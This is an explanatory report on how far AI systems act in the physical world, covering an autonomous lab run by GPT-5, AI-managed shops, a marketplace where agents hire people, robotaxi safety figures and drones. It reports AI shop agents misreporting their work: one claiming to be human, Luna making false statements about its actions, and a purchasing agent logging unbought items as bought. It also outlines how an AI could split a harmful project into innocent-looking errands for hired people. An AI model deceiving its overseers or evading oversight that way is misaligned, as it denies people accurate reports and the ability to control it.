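Laboratory plates are standardised, which makes them easier for robots to handle than cups, towels and kitchens, which all differ. The common 384-well plate has 16 rows and 24 columns, and neighbouring wells are 4.5 mm apart, so a program can calculate the position of every well from one corner, without a camera. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, each instrument has its own cart with a six-jointed arm, which moves plates between the instrument and a track that connects the carts.

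Researchers call a laboratory "self-driving" if an algorithm uses its results to choose the next experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the algorithm starts from what is known, selects an experiment and translates it into a protocol. Instruments carry out the protocol, and software analyses the data and updates the algorithm's model. The algorithm is often Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that predicts the results of untried experiments and favours those whose predicted results are promising or very uncertain.

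### One cycle at Ginkgo

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which a language model chose the experiments. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing cells. Technicians break bacteria open and mix the contents, called lysate, with energy sources, salts, DNA that encodes the protein, and other ingredients. GPT-5 had to find the recipe with the lowest cost per gram of protein. The test protein glows green, so measuring the glow shows how much protein a well contains.

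In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed a plate by writing a file that listed the ingredients of 78 mixtures, each of which went into four wells. A program rejected any design that broke the laboratory's rules, for example by using an unavailable ingredient. Some designs failed this check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

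Ginkgo's software turned each accepted design into instructions for the instruments. One instrument used sound to shoot tiny droplets of the variable ingredients into the wells. Others added the DNA and the lysate, for a total of 20 microlitres per well, less than half a drop of water. The plate then usually spent 20 hours at 30°C. A plate reader measured the glow, and software converted it to grams of protein per litre by comparing it with wells that held known amounts. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry on possible explanations and designed the next plates.

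The team ran six rounds in six months, using 480 plates that GPT-5 designed. Including other tests, the project used more than 580 plates and tried 36,000 mixtures. Only two of the 480 designs had serious flaws that the check missed. One overfilled its wells, and the other had a unit conversion error that left only two sugars in each well.

### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The figure that the project tried to reduce was

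cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

The project's best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best earlier recipe, which came from another research group. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.4, and cost about $1,283 per litre, down from $1,676.

GPT-5's choices explain only part of the saving. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. The new recipe uses less of both, but Smith and colleagues list these lower amounts as standard for all their reactions, so GPT-5 mostly varied the cheaper ingredients. The cheaper ingredients account for about $65 of the $393 saved per litre.

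GPT-5 contributed mainly to the higher yield, and people helped with that too. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate, while GPT-5 got access to the internet, data analysis software and the other group's paper. The next round's results were much better, but because these changes coincided, it's impossible to tell how much each one contributed. GPT-5 had proposed several of the other group's key ingredients before it received their paper, which suggests that it wasn't just copying them.

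The paper describes human involvement in the experiments as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. That is fair for the daily running of the laboratory, but people also wrote all the instrument protocols, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and reformulated solutions that the machines dispensed unevenly. They retested the best recipes by hand in 2 ml tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. In the 384-well plates, the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier recipe.

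The team optimised the recipes for a single protein. When it tried one recipe on 12 other proteins, it detected nine, but only six were present in large enough amounts to show up in a standard laboratory test.

### Coscientist and the A-Lab

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in a system called Coscientist. According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), the system could plan and run experiments, interpret the measurements and repair its own code when something failed. Its six test tasks included improving a reaction that uses palladium to join two molecules. People still carried plates between machines, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the original paper called Coscientist's work "semi-autonomous".

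The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also from 2023, needed less human help but had problems with its measurements. It tried to make inorganic compounds that computer models had predicted would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, an X-ray instrument scanned the product, and machine-learning software estimated which compounds it contained. If there was too little of the target compound, the system tried another recipe. The team reported making 41 of 58 targets in 17 days and described them as new materials.

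Chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the software had often misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms are mixed at random. The software had not distinguished these from the predicted compounds, in which the same atoms have an orderly arrangement.

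Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. He said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the machinery, which did mix, heat and scan powders day and night, but not of the claim about new materials. If the software mistakes a known compound for a new one, the system records a success and moves on to the next target, so it never corrects the error. GPT-5's task was easier in this respect, because the glow is a fairly direct measure of how much protein is present.

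### Newer laboratories

Some newer systems use a language model to watch for such problems. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), Bayesian optimisation runs the routine cycle, and a language model intervenes only when the results need interpretation or the plan has to change. In one experiment, the system tried to bring the angle at which a droplet meets a surface to between 64° and 66°. The model identified a measurement failure partway through and corrected it. The angle fell from 71.4° to 67.8°, slightly above the target range. In a five-day chemistry experiment, the system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 attempts.

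Language models may also be better than Bayesian optimisation at choosing experiments. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compared the two on the simple task of mixing dyes to match a target colour. The equipment ran for more than 24 hours in total without human intervention, taking about five minutes per mixture. The language model matched the colour in fewer attempts, but this is weak evidence because the two methods had only six runs between them.

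An automated laboratory can only do what its instruments and protocols allow. At Ginkgo, for example, GPT-5 could make thousands of mixtures but couldn't have wiped up a spill. In *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a language model improved a pipetting robot's accuracy by adjusting six settings, such as how fast the robot drew up liquid. The model could do this from a one-sentence request because the robot already had suitable workflows.

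### AI shopkeepers

Shops have no equivalent of the standard plate, so an AI system that runs a shop needs people for nearly all the physical work. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money at first. It sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

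Newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to make Claudius stricter with customers, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. People also prevented some bad decisions. For example, Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone work as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

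Andon Labs gave its next AI manager, Luna, much more freedom. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders leased a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna, which also runs on Claude, chose the stock, prices and opening hours for the shop, Andon Market. It hired painters for work that most robots could not do. It found them on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them by card and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

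Luna also made mistakes. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna also had trouble interpreting what was in the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but felt he was almost running the store himself.

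### Who was in charge?

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a Fortune conference that AI agents were running real businesses without any human decision-makers. The first dismissal at Andon Market, two months later, shows that he was exaggerating. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

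Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages. This protects the workers from Luna's mistakes, but it also means that an AI system has never had sole authority over the shop.

Luna's shop hasn't made money either. By September, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini, and baristas make and serve the coffee. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most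 days. On many days, the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

Petersson thinks AI agents do best in simple businesses such as vending machines. They have trouble with many tasks at once. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs purchasing agent, it recorded some items as bought when they weren't and ordered everything the night before the event. The goods barely arrived in time.

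### Hiring strangers for errands

Luna's clerks have regular jobs, but an AI agent can also hire a stranger for a single errand. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, launched in February 2026. An agent can use it to search for people by skill, place and price, post a task, choose an applicant and pay. The agent can connect through the Model Context Protocol, as home assistants that control lights do. The service holds the money until the worker completes the task. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, the client pays an 18% commission on top of the price of the job.

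Some agents have used such services for real errands. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. But most of the demand seems to come from people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, almost all from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% involved physical action. The site labelled 676 of them as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Outsiders can't verify these labels. In one case, a person in Budapest earned $70 for holding up a sign that said an AI had hired them, but the client was an artist.

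The number of people on the site is a poor guide to how much work there is. RentAHuman lists about 800,000 profiles, roughly a thousand for each task in the audit. The site's count of available jobs was also misleading in February because it counted every worker place clients had ever offered, which, as *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) points out, is different from the number of active tasks.

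Many workers earned little or nothing. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. None of the four workers interviewed by the newspaper El País had received a task from an AI system, and a researcher complained that clients had never paid him for some of his work. Clients can't count on finding workers either. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that an offer of $40 to collect a package in San Francisco stood open for days. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls the service's success symbolic for now.

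RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for what an agent does and for paying the people it hires. That rule helps workers only if they can find out who the client is. A film-maker who applied for a $300 job told El País that he never learned who had posted it or who would have paid him.

### Does software need a body?

A program can't move anything by itself, but it can direct equipment and people, as a factory director does without touching the machines. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* opens with a common objection to worries about AI that overlooks this: "How could they possibly take over the world if they're just chatbots?" GPT-5 had thousands of mixtures made and measured, and Luna fitted out and opened a shop, without either directly controlling a humanoid or even a robot arm.

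People are the most versatile actuators an AI system can use. The robots in the best tabletop experiments still fail at some jobs a clerk does easily, such as finding something in the back room. A heating system carries out any valid command, but a person can work from a vague instruction and will often notice an absurd one, as the baristas in Stockholm did when they refused to cook the eggs.

But hiring a person is slower and less certain than using a connected device. A connected lock usually responds within seconds and reports its position, while an errand can take days, and the agent needs some way to check that it was done. Many listings therefore require evidence, and 37.1% of those in YeckehZaare's audit required a photo. A photo only helps if the model interprets it correctly, which Luna failed to do with the floor cover. The audit examined the listings but not whether anyone did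 the work, so it provides no completion rate to compare with a robot's success rate.

The objection is more convincing as a point about dependence. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't sign a lease, open a bank account in its own name or employ anyone. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and employs its staff. Luna also needed suppliers and working software. *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, mentions vendors who stopped replying and tools that didn't work. At Ginkgo, the experiments would have stopped within days if nobody had loaded more ingredients. The owner of either system could shut it down by canceling a card or closing an account.

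Such controls work best when somebody is watching. An agent with a funded account could hire people for a long time before anyone checked what they were doing, and the workers might not notice a problem. People will do a job without knowing its purpose. In Porto, someone earned €9 for a harmless errand, walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, although the listing gave no reason. A client could split a harmful project into errands that each look innocent, and AI safety activists have long warned that an AI system could do the same. Doing this on a large scale would take a lot of money, and so far neither of Andon Labs' AI managers has earned enough to cover its own shop's costs.

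## Driverless cars and drones

Driving a passenger across town or delivering a small parcel no longer always requires a person. In November 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week. Robots that handle objects are far behind. Figure's best humanoid robots still failed to make a bed in about a third of their attempts in unfamiliar homes.

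### Why avoiding contact came first

A driverless car should touch nothing but the road, so its software has to track where other things are and how they are moving, but it rarely matters how heavy, slippery or soft they are. A car also has more room for error than a robot inserting a plug, which may have less than a millimetre. An American freeway lane is about 3.7 m wide and a car about 2 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 85 cm to spare on each side.

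A driverless car can usually slow down or stop when its software is uncertain. Stopping is less useful for a robot that is handling something. For example, if a robot freezes while pouring tea, the tea keeps flowing.

Driving also produces better training data, because a car can record the angle of its steering wheel and the position of its pedals. Driving software has to produce these same commands, so every ordinary journey can serve as a demonstration.

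A driverless car that makes a mistake can kill someone, so these cars had to become extremely reliable before the public could use them. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

### The levels of driving automation

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels.

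| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls the speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Nothing while the system is driving |
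| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The SAE levels of driving automation describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the car, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 shuttle might drive without supervision on only one quiet street, while a Level 2 car might cross a continent with a person watching it. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and no car has reached Level 5.

### From sensors to steering

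Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and laser sensors called lidar. The software first compares the lidar readings with a stored map to find the car's position to within centimetres. It then identifies the vehicles, people and objects nearby, and predicts several paths that each might take over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of all of them, and a controller turns the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times per second. Neural networks do much of this processing, and some companies use a single network for nearly all of it.

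How far ahead the sensors need to reach depends on the speed. A car that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a deceleration a needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A driverless car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 16 m from 25 mph (11.2 m/s). From 65 mph (29.1 m/s) it needs about 85 m, so the software has to recognise a row of cones from much further away.

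The map contains lanes, kerbs, stop lines and the positions of traffic lights. The software uses it to work out where to look for a red light and what lies round a bend. The map can become outdated when roads change, so when workers close a lane, the software has to give its sensors priority over the map. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to mapped urban roads as one limit of Waymo's safety record.

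A Level 4 system may drive only in approved areas and conditions. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where Waymo may drive. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported that the department extended this area in November 2025 to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo still needed another agency's approval before it could operate a service in San Diego.

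When a company finds a problem, it can itself restrict where its cars drive or in what conditions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit because the software slowed the car but didn't stop it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions the same day. Waymo could make these changes much faster than it could teach its cars to judge the depth of water.

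### How Waymo compares its crashes with people's

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The underlying rates are 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles:

human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes
Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 crashes

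Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that every driverless car company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It includes any crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts this rate by giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and by allowing for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

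Neither adjustment could explain the whole difference. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. For crashes in which an airbag went off, Waymo makes no such allowance, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported, and its rate was still 82% lower. The airbag result also helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure, since the airbags work whether or not the car is empty.

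The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human drivers in each city. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49.

Waymo's cars are especially good at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. The company doesn't publish who was at fault, so these figures can't show how often another driver ran into a Waymo.

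Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer than expected, which works out at about three crashes instead of 58. With only three crashes, chance could have a large effect on the result. If the 58 were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 85% to 99%. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an average driver would be expected to cause only about three in 271 million miles.

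The comparison is with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The comparison also pools old and new versions of the software, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so the study probably included few miles there.

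These results are consistent with a rising number of crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars, while the accident rate per mile fell.

For a typical ride of ten miles, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles works out to about one injury crash per 150,000 rides. No robot that handles household objects is nearly that reliable. But a car can also fail without hitting anything, by breaking the law or endangering people.

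### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused the service, recalled its fleet and updated the software, and the cars began returning to freeways in late July.

The update didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and officers had to block it. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its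 other markets.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered in 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9. The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. Waymo had no final remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways.

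The other recall followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says the car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would remember that the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6.

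Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so these incidents don't undermine the 82% figure, but the figure doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safe on freeways either. The filing for the earlier recall suggests why freeways are difficult. According to the filing, the problem arose partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Stopping suddenly at 65 mph can cause a crash, so a car can't fall back on stopping as easily on a freeway as on a city street.

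City driving also has unsolved problems. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the known violations happened after it.

### Tesla and Baidu

Waymo's main rivals are Tesla, the electric car maker, and Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

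Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with employees aboard as safety monitors. By November 2026, the service ran at all hours in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a monitor still rode in the car. Tesla also has a two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, with no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Dallas, its second city, on November 19.

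Waymo's driverless cars cover far more distance than Tesla's, although Tesla has more of them registered in Texas. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Tesla cars registered for driverless use in the state, against 1,321 from Waymo. Distance is a better measure because a registered car may not be in use. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's fleet passed one million miles without a monitor around the start of September. Waymo's cars were already driving four million miles a week in February.

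Tesla's record is too short to support strong conclusions about safety. In July, the company reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses, drivers would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-four chance of having none.

Apollo Go is much closer to Waymo in size. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or roughly 250,000 a week. Its cars had driven more than 390 million km by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), though this total includes driving with a person aboard. Its network of 30 cities includes some where it was only testing, such as London and Hong Kong.

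| | Waymo | Tesla | Baidu's Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 15 US metropolitan areas | Eight US cities without a monitor | 30 cities, some only for testing |
| Distance without a person in charge aboard | 271 million miles by June | Over 1.2 million miles by mid-October | Over 149 million miles by August |
| Rides per week | Over 500,000 in November | Not published | About 250,000 in early 2026 |

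The distance given for Tesla is a minimum. Tesla's cars had driven 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas and farther in Austin.

Baidu (2026) gave one safety figure when it announced its launch on Uber's app in Dubai. It said its fully driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment per 14.4 million km (8.9 million miles). Waymo averages one per 3.4 million miles if airbags in any vehicle count, and about one per 20 million miles if only airbags in its own cars count. Baidu did not say which definition it used, and traffic in Wuhan differs from traffic in Phoenix, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies on safety.

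### What the remote helpers do

All these services have people who help the cars remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how this works. The truck company Aurora replied that its helpers could only advise and could not steer a truck (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other companies gave similar accounts, except Tesla, which lets a helper steer a stuck car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

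Waymo's letter describes the process in most detail. When a car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a pool of helpers, and the car keeps driving or waits. A helper may simply check whether the car is empty or clean, or may draw a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the path or delay following it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car lets a cyclist pass before it follows the helper's suggestion. Most exchanges last seconds, and the software resolves the great majority of questions before anyone answers.

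Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

Connection delay matters less when Waymo's remote helpers advise the car instead of driving it. A signal takes a median of 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and helpers in the Philippines, and 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States. A car going 25 mph covers 2.8 m in 250 milliseconds, which would be dangerous if the helper had to brake for a child, but the car brakes automatically.

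*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is more sceptical and cites a case in which a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information. This is a good objection to the companies' assurance that their cars ignore unsafe advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But it asks for help when it is uncertain, and may then be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

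### How many cars per helper

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of helpers on duty at about 70 at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. The simplest ratio is

3,000 cars / 70 helpers ≈ 43 cars per helper

The number of rides is more informative, because not every car is on the road at once. 400,000 rides a week average about 2,380 an hour, or 34 for each helper. Even if the helpers never paused, they could give each ride an average of only 1 minute 46 seconds.

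Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour. If they average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, and the company's human helpers can attend to at most about 4% of those at once. The cars therefore can't depend on people to steer them, the way many humanoid robots do in demonstrations.

The ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. If a typical request takes ten seconds, 70 helpers could answer as many as ten per ride, but there might be only one request in every ten rides. Waymo and the other six companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo considers the number a trade secret and says only that requests per mile have fallen. This gap in the evidence matters because a car that needs advice once a month is considerably more autonomous than one that needs it on every trip.

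An average also doesn't show how many cars might need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. The company later said that its cars had sent a surge of requests to confirm it was safe to proceed, and the helpers couldn't keep up.

The 70 helpers are only a small part of Waymo's workforce. Other people clean, charge and repair the cars, and collect them when they get stuck. Most of that work involves handling objects, so the jobs left for people are largely those that are still hard for robots.

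### Delivery drones

Drones can avoid contact with objects even more than cars can, since open air has few obstacles. They can have four different abilities: keeping steady, following a route, tracking a target that a person has chosen, and choosing a target themselves.

Nearly every small drone can keep itself steady. A drone with four rotors that tips by 5° accelerates sideways at about 0.86 m/s² (9.8 × tan 5°) and drifts 1.7 m in two seconds. An onboard computer reads motion sensors and adjusts the four motors hundreds of times per second or more, faster than any pilot could. The pilot only has to indicate a direction, but a drone with no other ability is still a teleoperated machine.

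Zipline, an American company, operates delivery drones whose software flies the whole route without a person steering. It began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, and announced in January 2026 that it had made two million deliveries. American regulators still require a pilot to be responsible for each flight, but one pilot can oversee several drones.

These companies have also designed their deliveries to avoid difficult contact. Zipline's original drones drop packages by parachute. Drones from Wing, another Alphabet company, hover several metres above a garden and lower the package on a cord. People load and collect the packages, so the drones never have to open a gate or find a doorbell.

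Temporary obstacles are a problem for drones too. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence of all four abilities, but the evidence is less reliable for each successive one. Both armies have reasons to exaggerate or hide what their drones can do.

Most of the small attack drones in the war in Ukraine began as teleoperated machines. A pilot wearing video goggles steers the drone, and software keeps it steady. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in lorries. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator. The news site 404 Media identified the autopilot as ArduPilot, a free program that hobbyists also use.

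Long-range drones follow routes. Russia's Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design, fly hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that someone has entered before launch. Jamming the satellite signals makes this harder, because a drone that has to rely on its motion sensors soon gets lost. A constant error of only 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration grows to

½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 m

after ten minutes. Some drones therefore compare the ground below with stored images, much as Waymo's cars compare lidar readings with a map.

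A drone's radio link often fails just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill. Tracking software solves this problem by letting the pilot mark a vehicle in the video, after which the drone steers itself towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The average number of drones needed per hit would then fall from between five and ten to fewer than two. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but armies have bought the technology in large numbers. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company Auterion would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year.

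An attack drone makes contact with its target only once, and it doesn't need to control the force or keep the target intact. Steering into a vehicle is therefore more like avoiding one than like picking up a cup.

There is far less evidence of drones choosing targets. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks without human control, and that they could recognise 64 types of military object. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Neither account shows how often this happened or how often the software chose wrongly. Bondar found that people in Ukraine still decided whether to attack, and that full autonomy was a goal rather than normal practice.

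A drone can choose a target without advanced AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives at any radar that switches on, a rule hardly more complicated than a thermostat's. Telling a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is surrendering from one who isn't, is much harder, and a drone can't correct a mistake after it strikes.

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported.

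## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Factories have far more robots than the roughly 4,500 driverless cars in Waymo's fleet. The IFR (2026), the robot industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, up 11%. These figures imply that about 190,000 older robots went out of service.

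Most industrial robots repeat programmed motions, because that is the cheapest way to do a job that never changes. If an engineer spends 100 hours programming an arm that then works on 200,000 car bodies, the programming takes 1.8 seconds per car. The finished program is also usually faster and more predictable than a learned policy. The IFR's total of 5 million robots is therefore weak evidence of AI agency, though it is good evidence that machines can be strong, precise and durable. Some of these robots do use cameras or trained models to find parts, but the total doesn't show how many.

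Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most of these are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker. They have no arms, so they don't count as industrial robots. Central software decides which robot goes where, and Amazon introduced an AI model that year to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Running the fleet takes more decisions than running a line of welding arms, but nearly all of them are about routes.

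### How many humanoids there are

Far fewer robots run on learned models, and no one has published a total. Humanoids are the easiest group to count, but counting only them leaves out other robots that run on learned models, such as Amazon's Vulcan arm. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) gives one of the first industry-wide figures for humanoids, from the IFR. The figure covers sales to industrial and professional buyers but not to consumers or armies.

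Humanoid robot shipments grew very quickly in 2026, though estimates differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts for the first half of the year, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a fourth, from the research firm IDC.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
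| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
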